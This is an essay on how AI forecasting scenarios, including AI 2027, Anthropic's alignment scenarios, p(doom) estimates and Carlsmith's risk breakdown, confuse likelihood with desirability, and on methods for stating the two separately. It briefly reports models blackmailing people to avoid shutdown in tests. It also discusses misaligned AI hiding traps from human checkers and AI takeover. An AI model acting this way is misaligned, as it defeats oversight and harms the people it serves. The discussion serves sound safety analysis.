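AI 2027 calls its two endings "race" and "slowdown". These names describe the choice that leads to each ending and don't rank the results, although the website colours the race ending red and the slowdown ending green. The team first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible, and then added the slowdown ending because it wanted a "more hopeful" alternative.

AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending is "not a recommendation". It endorses slowing down over racing, but does not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. The slowdown ending was a guess at what would most likely keep humans in control, given the same starting point as the race ending. The team had tried to write a future closer to one they would endorse, but found it hard to make it realistic.

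The label "humans in control" doesn't specify which humans. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and American officials, including the President, has the power to change the AI's instructions. Its members wonder whether "everyone" whose interests the AI should balance means all people or only Americans, but they mostly avoid the question. Governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East watch uneasily as they lose influence.

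Readers labelled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* in very different ways. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarised the choice in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) as utopia "from the US perspective" or annihilation "from any human's perspective", stating whose perspective each label takes. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the website of MIRI, an institute that warns against building superintelligence, describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". "Optimistic" here refers to how probable the ending is, as "three miracles" did for Shell's planners in 1972. Semafor, a news site, later summed up *AI 2027* as a gloomy prediction that humanity "doesn't make it", which leaves out the slowdown ending.

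The date also caused trouble, because the title could give only one and many readers took it as the year the team expected human-level AI. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year, while its median estimates were somewhat later. If the chance of arrival is 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and lower in every other year, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 could still be below 50 percent.

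In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, the ending it did want, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 2040*'s launch post that this is what "should" happen, not what "will" happen. The scenario itself presents only the deal as a recommendation, and what follows from it as a prediction. Under the typology of Börjeson and colleagues, the deal is normative and the rest answers a "what if" question.

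The authors also put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Those figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.2 × 0.85). Readers learn that the authors want this future but don't expect it, which the word "optimistic" would have left unclear.

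Even so, the team describes how good the plan is in different ways. They call it a "positive vision" on the website and the "least bad plan" they know of in the launch post. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Plan A also changed how the team described its earlier work. *AI 2040* summarises the two endings of *AI 2027* as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, though the second had earlier been called "more hopeful". The team's values need not have changed, since almost anything is more hopeful than extinction. Rule by a small committee was the better of two futures, and it became something to avoid once the team added a third.

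### Futurama or AI-Dystopia?

Aaronson and Barak modelled their AI worlds on a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds that differ in which computing problems are hard. He called the bleakest one "Pessiland", because its inhabitants can neither solve the hard problems they care about nor use them to make secure codes. A mathematician could in principle prove which of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, but no proof could settle which AI world is real, because two of the lines between the AI worlds are value judgements.

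The first question is whether AI progress stalls. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle. If not, the next question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form. If it does, the good outcome is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, the good outcome is Singularia, where benevolent superintelligence brings abundance, and the bad one is Paperclipalypse, where AI destroys humanity.

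Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and widens access to health care and education. In AI-Dystopia, it takes away many people's jobs, enriches a small elite and extends surveillance. These differences are factual, and a statistician could tell the two apart in clear cases. But a real future might have features of both, for example if world poverty halved while governments gained the ability to read every private message. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they disagree about the present.

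The probability of Futurama therefore combines a prediction with a value judgement. Suppose two people both think there is a 60 percent chance that AI transforms a recognisable civilisation, and agree in detail about what would happen. One cares most about poverty and gives Futurama 50 of those 60 percentage points, while the other cares most about privacy and gives it 10. The 40-point difference comes entirely from their values, although it looks like a disagreement about the future.

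The other pair depends much less on values, because whether people are still alive is a question of fact. A follower of Derek Shiller might approve of a future without humans if happier artificial minds had replaced them, but few readers would confuse it with Singularia.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor say their title, "AI as Normal Technology", describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how people should treat it. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

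Of the three claims, someone can accept one of the first two and reject the other. The AI Futures Project answered the essay with one called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides then agreed that AI would mostly remain a normal technology until far more capable systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They largely shared the description and disagreed about the prediction, which is hard to tell from the opposing titles.

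The prescription can also be separated from the prediction. The power loom was a normal technology in this sense, but a weaver who lost a living to it might still have wanted drastic government action. Someone could also be 90 percent confident in the prediction and think that the 10 percent chance of its being wrong justifies strict limits on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such limits concentrate power and make society more fragile, and that it is better to invest in resilience, which helps whether or not the prediction is right. That argument depends on the harms and benefits of each policy and doesn't follow from the prediction alone.

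But the prediction, though logically distinct from the prescription, partly depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in areas such as medicine partly because safety rules and professional caution hold it back. If governments abolished the rules, a slow and controlled future would become less likely. Rapid gains in AI capabilities don't refute the prediction by themselves, since it is mainly about how people and organisations adopt AI.

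The word "normal" obscures these distinctions because it can mean either "usual" or "as things should be". A reader who rejects the title may be rejecting any of the three claims. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for listing the claims, which few scenario writers do, but people who repeat the title usually omit the list.

### Asking experts for a verdict or a speed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

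The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. These are probabilities of value judgements, because each respondent decided what counted as good or bad. One researcher may have counted a permanent dictatorship as extremely bad, while another counted only extinction. Two answers of 5 percent can therefore refer to different events, and a newspaper that reports "a 5 percent chance of extinction" mistakes the category's example for the whole category.

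The survey also asked directly about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in three versions, and the mean answers ranged from about 14 to 19 percent. These figures are higher than the 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes as a whole, although anyone who thinks such an event extremely bad should give it no higher a probability than the whole category. The comparison isn't exact, because not everyone answered the same questions. People may also give an outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 percent among five categories than when they consider it alone. Either way, the answers depend on more than the respondents' beliefs about AI.

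The Forecasting Research Institute calls its three scenarios slow, moderate and rapid, which describes the pace of AI progress without judging whether the outcome is good. It asks a panel that includes computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and forecasters with good records which scenario will best match the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid one, it outperforms the best software engineers, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In results from late 2025, the experts on average gave the slow scenario 28 percent and the rapid one 23 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one.

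The 23 percent is useful both to people who hope for rapid progress and to people who fear it. Because the institute publishes numbers, readers don't have to guess whether "moderate" means most likely, as they do with the climate modellers' "Medium". The names still simplify the futures a little, because each description bundles several abilities together. A respondent who expects AI to be superb at engineering but mediocre at writing novels has to decide which matters more before choosing a speed.

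## Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in alignment strategy

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to that of a chess novice, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align AI far beyond human ability, so anyone planning research has to make assumptions about the difficulty. Researchers call these assumptions optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they imply that the task is easy or hard. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, for instance, Christiano is "optimistic" about several techniques for checking and training AI, while MIRI is "pessimistic" about them. The words describe how hard a technical problem is, not how likely a future is or how good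 it would be.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic divides the possible difficulty of alignment, from very easy to impossible, into three groups of scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because methods that existed in 2023 are largely enough. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

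Anthropic's plan depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, the company's safety work mostly brings forward the benefits of AI, and it might shift to helping policymakers with the "structural risks" of advanced AI. If alignment is moderately difficult, the company would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. If alignment is impossible, the company would gather evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm" so that others can prevent the development of dangerous AI. A "near-pessimistic" scenario could mean halting AI progress while researchers work on safety. Anthropic adds that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore resolved to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

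In an online discussion of the document, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, declined to give an official distribution. He wrote that views within the company averaged out to roughly equal odds for the three scenarios, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was "absolutely terrifying". Equal odds depend on how one divides the possibilities, as they did with Dator's four futures. Anthropic splits the intermediate class into "medium-easy" and "medium-hard", and equal odds over the resulting four classes would cut the pessimistic share from 33 to 25 percent.

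The optimistic class also combines two separate claims, that the problem is easy and that catastrophe is unlikely. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, points out that people could still fail if alignment were easy, though he doesn't expect Anthropic to. A company in a hurry might skip a safety step that it knew how to take. Nate Soares of MIRI is fairly pessimistic about humanity's odds, but the label "pessimist" would probably mislead readers about his reasons. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks the problem is extraordinarily difficult in purely technical terms. A big reason is that almost nobody is working on the parts he considers central.

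### What the company says now

Anthropic's researchers have since learned more about present systems, and they still disagree about future ones. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that he has never been more optimistic. In tests, fairly simple changes to training had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. But researchers could still read and understand what those models did, and he warns that aligning systems whose actions nobody understands is still an unsolved problem. He hopes to align a model that is as good as people at alignment research and let it work on the remaining problems.

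Hubinger uses a scale, drawn by Olah, on which alignment could be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or solving P versus NP, a notoriously deep question in computer science. He thinks that training away easily detected misbehaviour is a steam-engine problem, and that the evidence so far has done little to rule out Apollo-level difficulty. He also gives separate figures for separate dangers, which are much more informative than the label "somewhat pessimistic". In early 2024 he put the chance that a model would become catastrophically misaligned just from learning to predict text at 5 to 10 percent, and by late 2025 he had lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent. His earlier estimate for the danger from training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, was 20 to 25 percent, and in late 2025 he still considered that danger the most worrying.

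In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the right decisions can make the risks of AI "very small", and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This places the burden of proof differently from the 2023 document, in which Anthropic undertook to treat the pessimistic scenario as a live possibility until it had evidence against it. Under Amodei's statement, the company would continue until it was persuaded that safe AI is impossible. A company that was unsure would therefore be bound by the 2023 commitment but not by Amodei's.

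Critics have noticed a similar shift in the company's commitments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of dropping, in the latest version of its safety policy, its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### When easy alignment is bad news

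Even Anthropic's optimistic scenarios include harm from misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. A technique that makes AI reliably follow its developer's wishes will work for any developer, whatever those wishes are. Leike notes that the "flip side" of models being easy to steer is that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable as the real one. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that alignment is less difficult than Yudkowsky believes. One reader asked whether the essay's optimistic arguments would still hold if somebody chose to reward an AI for bad actions.

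"Optimistic" is a poor name for the scenario in which alignment is easy if some readers have good reason to dread it. Someone whose greatest fear is a small group holding power that nobody can take away, as the committee does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, might prefer alignment to be moderately hard. A would-be dictator who can't trust his AI soldiers has a reason to hesitate, and easy alignment removes it. People with this fear wouldn't want alignment to be impossible, because an AI that seized power for itself would be no easier to remove than a dictator.

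### Where to put the effort

Four quantities are at work in these discussions. A world *s*, meaning here a way that the difficulty of alignment could turn out, has a probability, p(*s*), and a value to some evaluator, u_i(*s*). It also has a technical difficulty. The last quantity is the gain, which is how much better that world would turn out if people did a given amount of extra work now. For someone deciding what to work on, the priority of a world is

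priority = p(*s*) × gain from the work in *s*

An invented example uses three worlds:

| World | Probability | Gain from the work | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

A world where alignment is moderately difficult deserves the most effort, although an easy world is more likely and most evaluators would consider it better. Extra work adds little in an easy world, where things would probably go well anyway, or in a hard one, where it would probably fail. Olah gives this reason for much of Anthropic's research. He thinks the most efficient use of effort at present is work that raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent in a world of medium difficulty. He calls such worlds "relatively optimistic" and soon afterwards "medium difficulty", but only the second label explains why he prioritises them.

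The priorities would change as the work got done. Once the easiest projects for the middling world were finished, the gain from another one might fall from 20 to 3, and its priority to 0.9, slightly below the other two. A large organisation therefore has a reason to spread its effort, and Anthropic describes its approach as a portfolio.

The benefit of a slowdown also depends on its timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, replying in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near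 that far ahead of China, he concludes that it would probably also take an international agreement. Both want a slowdown, and both could call themselves optimistic about what it would achieve, but they disagree about how hard alignment is and therefore how much one extra year would help.

The gain contains a value judgement, although it looks like an engineering estimate. It is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by how much better success is than failure, and the second factor depends on the evaluator's values. Suppose one person gives the middling world a gain of 20 because the work makes extinction less likely. Another agrees about every probability but expects the resulting tools to serve a few powerful companies, and puts the gain at 3. The second person therefore gives the middling world the lowest priority of the three, and no experiment on alignment techniques would settle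 the disagreement.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Alignment researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that they do this for several reasons, which they often confuse. He uses a distinction Mary Phuong suggested between reasons to *believe* that things will go badly and reasons to *work on* the cases where they do.

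One reason to make pessimistic assumptions is the presence of an adversary. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans contain a trap they would miss, a capable AI will look for exactly those plans. Training, by contrast, doesn't search for dangerous models, so if half the models it could find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about 50 percent. Shlegeris admits that he mixed up these two cases until shortly before he wrote the post.

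Researchers can choose to work on a pessimistic scenario without expecting it to happen. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a code that is secure under this assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. Similarly, researchers sometimes design a safety method on the assumption that they will have no tools for examining a model's inner workings. They may well expect to have such tools but want a method that doesn't rely on them.

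Small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that terrorists will infiltrate the staff who label an AI's training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred other dangers as plausible as that one. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Dealing with the dangers one by one would then be worth somebody's time.

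Another of his reasons comes close to the priority formula. Suppose the chance of success, *P*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises as alignment research gets further ahead of the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is then proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50 percent and 0.0099 when *P* is either 1 or 99 percent. The same progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even as it does at either extreme. On this argument, researchers should look for worlds where the odds are closer to even, which are worse than expected for those who expect success and better than expected for those who expect disaster.

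A researcher who says "assume the worst" may be making a forecast, setting a standard for a design or choosing a target. Calling the assumption far-fetched is an objection only to the forecast. The remaining objection is that a method that works under the harshest assumptions may take years longer to develop than one that relies on tools researchers will probably have. In a race between companies, the slower method might arrive too late.

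*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses "worst-case" in yet another sense, for measures that reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes. "Worst" there ranks outcomes by value, while Shlegeris mostly uses it to describe the conditions under which a safety method has to work. A problem that is easy to solve could still have the worst consequences if everyone neglected it.

### Convenient assumptions

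Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, attacked the opposite habit in his 2022 post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who decides to act as if it will work, reasoning that if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky answers that a person who plans on a false assumption is no longer dealing with the real world.

His point holds arithmetically when a plan depends on several assumptions. If a plan needs five independent things to be true, and each has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, even though each assumption seemed reasonable alone. Soares made a related complaint in 2022, when he reviewed a range of research proposals and explained why he thought the field was neglecting a hard part of the problem, the point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its alignment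 fails to keep up.

Mowshowitz makes this kind of charge against Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He writes that Amodei "has to take this position", that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy of staying at the front of the field and setting an example there. Readers therefore have a reason to check Amodei's belief carefully, though it may be true even if it is convenient for Anthropic.

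*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, a post by an Anthropic employee, responds to pessimism like Soares's by arguing that there isn't enough evidence to predict confidently how difficult future problems will be. This is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that alignment will be hard, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that it will be moderately difficult.

Anthropic has a better defence in the priority formula, which allows researchers to aim at the middling world without believing they are in it. But the formula applies only to work that does no harm in the other worlds. Suppose the work is training more powerful models in order to study them, and in the hard world this brings disaster closer. If the gain there is −40 instead of 5, the total over the three worlds is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × (−40) = −1, so the project does more harm than good. It would be worth doing only if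 the harm in the hard world were below 35. A strategist who leaves that world out of the sum because nothing can be done about it makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

### What counts as doom

People in the field often sum up their outlook in a single number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. This number combines a prediction with a value judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as doom. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated the probabilities of several outcomes: 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and 46 percent that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. His p(doom) could accurately be reported as 20 or 46 percent, depending on which outcome is counted as doom.

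The first two figures are close together but refer to different events, since an AI that took power might leave people alive, and most people could die in a war that no AI started. The third depends far more on values, because judging that humanity has lost its potential requires a view of what that potential was. Some philosophers would consider MacAskill's common-sense utopia a serious loss, although nearly everybody else would consider it a triumph.

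A vague definition also lets a speaker avoid the question. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". If going wrong includes extinction, the chance of extinction can be no higher than that, but Amodei didn't give viewers a number or list what might go wrong.

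Hubinger was much more specific in September 2026, when he put the risk that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He stressed that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence built with the help of earlier AI (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that the public would take this for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that a clear definition doesn't make a number reliable, but it does at least let people who disagree with Hubinger know that they are disagreeing about the same event.

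The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further in separating facts from values. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability on condition that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build powerful AI agents that make and carry out plans (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
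4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has lost all its power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives 5.4 percent, and including the sixth lowers the result to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The sixth step is largely a value judgement, and because he lists it separately, readers can substitute their own figure. Someone who would welcome AI as humanity's heir might give it 20 percent instead of 95. Their p(doom) would then be about 1 percent, even though they agreed with Carlsmith's original figures for what AI was likely to do.

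Carlsmith also tried to define success in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). By his definition, people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, kept control of them and become able to obtain the main benefits such agents can offer. If they prevent a loss of control by never building the agents, they have avoided the problem without solving it. Someone who thinks humanity should never build superintelligence can therefore hope that nobody solves alignment in this sense.

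Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment is narrower than "AI goes well", which makes it more useful for prediction. A government could meet this definition and then use its obedient AI to rule for ever. Someone still has to decide what counts as the "main benefits", and a patient and a general would list different ones. But two researchers who agree on a list can compare their estimates of success and argue separately about whether they would want to live in the resulting world.

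## Ways to state likelihood and desirability separately

Carlsmith listed his value judgement as a separate step, so readers can replace it and keep his forecasts. A strategy team can do the same for a set of scenarios. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly used one at a time.

| Step | What the team does | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names each future after its causes | Readers mistake a ranking for a description |
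| 2 | Fixes observable criteria that decide, on a set date, which future has occurred | People use one name for different events |
| 3 | Asks forecasters for the probability of each future | Readers guess the odds from titles or from the order of the list |
| 4 | Asks named evaluators to score each future on named measures | One group's ranking passes for everyone's |
| 5 | Publishes the probabilities and the scores in two tables | A change in the forecast looks like a change for the better or worse |
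| 6 | Only then chooses policies | The team bends its forecast to suit a plan it already favours |

Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that dividing a judgement into parts also lets specialists contribute where they are most needed and shows people where their priorities differ. A computer scientist can estimate how fast AI will improve without deciding for everyone whether jobs matter more than growth. Wright and colleagues also want planners to consider people who are often excluded from decisions that affect them, including future generations. The evaluators in step 4 should therefore include people other than those who paid for the report.

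### Names and criteria

The three futures in the earlier example, Fast, Steady and Slow, had names but no definitions. Suppose the team defines them by the share of month-long office projects that AI can complete without help at the end of 2030. Fast means more than 75 percent, Steady means from 25 to 75 percent, and Slow means less than 25 percent. Exactly one of these futures must occur, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

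The team then adds causes to the names, such as "Fast: AI speeds up its own research" and "Slow: electricity runs short". If regulation could also slow AI down, "Slow: regulation" needs its own entry, because a government would respond to it differently. With a plausibility threshold, splitting Slow in two removed it from the set and changed everyone's best case, but the split doesn't change expected values. The jobs-first evaluator gives Slow 80 points, so two halves with a probability of 0.15 each contribute 12 points apiece, for the same total of 24 that Slow contributed before the split.

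Vague criteria have caused problems. The European Environment Agency describes a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research in which people interpreted the scenario axes in three contradictory ways. The project still went ahead, and its publications treated the axes differently. Criteria with a number and a date would have revealed the disagreement early, but they wouldn't have settled what to measure. For example, a team that counts office projects may overlook AI's effects on warfare.

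### Asking two questions

Dator's workshops separate likelihood from desirability. After a group has discussed life in its assigned future, Dator asks how probable that future is and then how close it is to the group's preferred future. The group also lists five things to do now to bring about the future's desirable aspects and five to prevent the undesirable ones, so it does not have to call the whole future good or bad.

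The group answers jointly, which can hide disagreement. Dator recommends that participants also write down their own answers anonymously, because the person who reports for the group often omits important details. A team could also collect ratings before the discussion, because Dator tells participants to make the best of their future, which may make it seem more appealing.

Delphi panels can ask experts over several rounds how likely and how desirable a scenario is. Ecken and colleagues found that panellists who liked a projection more tended to think it more probable, and proposed a correction. A team can instead report how the estimates vary with preference. Suppose half the panel would welcome the Fast scenario and on average gives it 30 percent, while the other half dreads it and gives it 10 percent. The overall average is 20 percent, but readers should see all three figures so that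 they can consider whether the enthusiasts know more or are merely hopeful. A corrected average would hide the difference between the two groups.

### One forecast, three reactions

Suppose new evidence leads the forecasters to change the probability of Fast from 0.2 to 0.4, Steady from 0.5 to 0.4, and Slow from 0.3 to 0.2, while the evaluators keep all their scores the same.

| Evaluator | Old expected value | New expected value | Change |
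|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 56 | 68 | +12 |
| Jobs first | 56 | 44 | −12 |
| Catastrophe-averse | 52 | 38 | −14 |

For the growth-first evaluator, the new figure is 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. The forecast is good news for this evaluator and bad news for the other two, so a headline such as "Outlook for AI improves" would be accurate for only one of the three.

The old labels would have hidden this change. Fast is still the best case for the growth-first evaluator, and Slow is still the best case for the others. "Most likely" no longer identifies a single future, because Fast and Steady are tied. With a plausibility threshold of 0.25, Fast would enter the set and Slow would leave it, so the jobs-first evaluator's best case would fall from 80 points to 60.

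A team may want to combine the three rows into one number. If the scales are comparable and each evaluator counts equally, the average falls from about 55 to 50. If the growth-first evaluator gets 60 percent of the weight and the others get 20 percent each, the weighted average rises from about 55 to 57. Whether things have improved "overall" depends on these weights, which forecasting can't determine.

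The table of scores can also contain hidden forecasts. The catastrophe-averse evaluator gave Fast 0 points, Steady 50 and Slow 90. Suppose this person cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, and gives 100 points to certain safety and 0 to certain catastrophe. The score of 50 for Steady then reflects an estimated 50 percent chance of catastrophe if progress is steady. Someone with identical values who put that chance at 20 percent would give Steady 80 points. The two would seem to disagree about values when they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

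The team can fix this by moving the hidden forecast into the table of probabilities. It would ask its forecasters how likely a catastrophe is in each future, and ask the evaluators to score each future with and without one. This makes the tables longer, and a team can't do it for everything a scenario leaves out, but it should at least do it for whatever causes the largest differences in the scores.

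### Adding the preferred future last

Many teams also want to describe a future they would like to bring about. Dator leaves this until participants have explored the alternatives, because people who haven't done so tend to assume that present conditions will continue.

A Dutch project on the quantum internet, a network through which quantum computers could share information, followed a similar order. More than 50 people took part, according to *Advancing a Responsible Future Quantum Internet* (Van der Enden, Profitiliotis and Croese, 2025). The project collected almost 200 signs of change, grouped them into 14 themes and chose two uncertainties, which produced four extreme scenarios for 2050. Eight groups then examined what the network would mean for energy or health care in their assigned scenario, including its possible harms. The project put together a "desired future", with 18 outcomes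 drawn from the discussions, only after this step.

This order makes it harder for a team to present its hopes as the only plausible future, but it doesn't make the scenarios neutral. Van der Enden and colleagues acknowledge that all the participants lived in a democracy and worked in or around quantum technology, so they probably favoured democratic futures in which the network succeeds.

The researchers then compared the desired future with ten published principles for responsible quantum innovation. It scored well on most of them but poorly on preventing harmful uses and on intellectual property. For example, participants wanted secure access for everyone worldwide, which would also let criminals communicate in secret. Using an outside standard therefore revealed a conflict that the participants' own list had not resolved. The researchers did the scoring themselves and suggest that a broader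 group check it.

Shell labels its Horizon scenario normative and names the temperature target behind it. An AI scenario that describes a desired future should also be labelled normative, and the label should say who desires it. The scenario should also have its own probability, as Plan A does, so that readers don't mistake a goal for an expectation.

### Scenarios built from a policy's failures

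Another way to build scenarios is to start from a policy and ask when it would fail. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) describes scenario discovery, a method Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and mark each run in which the policy misses its goals. An algorithm then looks for a few conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario.

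A water agency in Southern California planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water by 2025. The plan ignored climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it in 200 simulated futures. Three of the six uncertain factors together explained the shortages: rain and snow decreased by at least 10 percent, the agency captured at least 3 percent less of that water underground, and the recycling programme missed its targets. The analysts called this scenario "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling", using the hydrologist's word "flashy" for water that runs off quickly. The name lists the causes without a value judgement.

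The analysts brought in probability only at the end. They compared the cost of shortages with the cost of unnecessary investment and found that extra spending on efficiency could be worthwhile if the scenario had more than a 25 percent chance. Their best estimate was 30 percent. The agency therefore needed to debate only whether this one probability was above 25 percent. A small revision to the estimate could have reversed the advice, so the analysts and managers then designed plans that add investments only if particular warning signs appear.

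Lempert argues that people find such scenarios hard to dismiss as arbitrary because they answer a narrow question that interests everyone involved. In the 2007 debate over a US terrorism insurance law, opponents called a similar analysis "insidious" but didn't dispute its choice of scenarios. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

The method still needs value judgements. Somebody has to say what counts as failure, and the water agency chose shortages. Somebody also has to decide how broadly to define the scenario. In another of Lempert's examples, analysts tested 384 combinations of energy technologies to find out when it would be very expensive for the United States to limit greenhouse gases:

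| Scenario defined by poor progress in | Share of its combinations that are costly | Share of all costly combinations it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

The broadest definition includes every costly combination but also many harmless ones. The narrowest includes few harmless combinations but leaves out 42 percent of the costly ones. An algorithm can calculate these figures, but whether leaving out a costly combination is worse than including a harmless one depends on who would suffer from each mistake.

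Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested the results of scenario discovery in two experiments and in interviews with experts. Users liked the greater accuracy and simplicity that analysts can get by combining several uncertain factors into one, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind. The experts found traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a problem includes, but thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs. These results show what people preferred, but not whether they made better decisions. Lempert says his claims need more rigorous tests.

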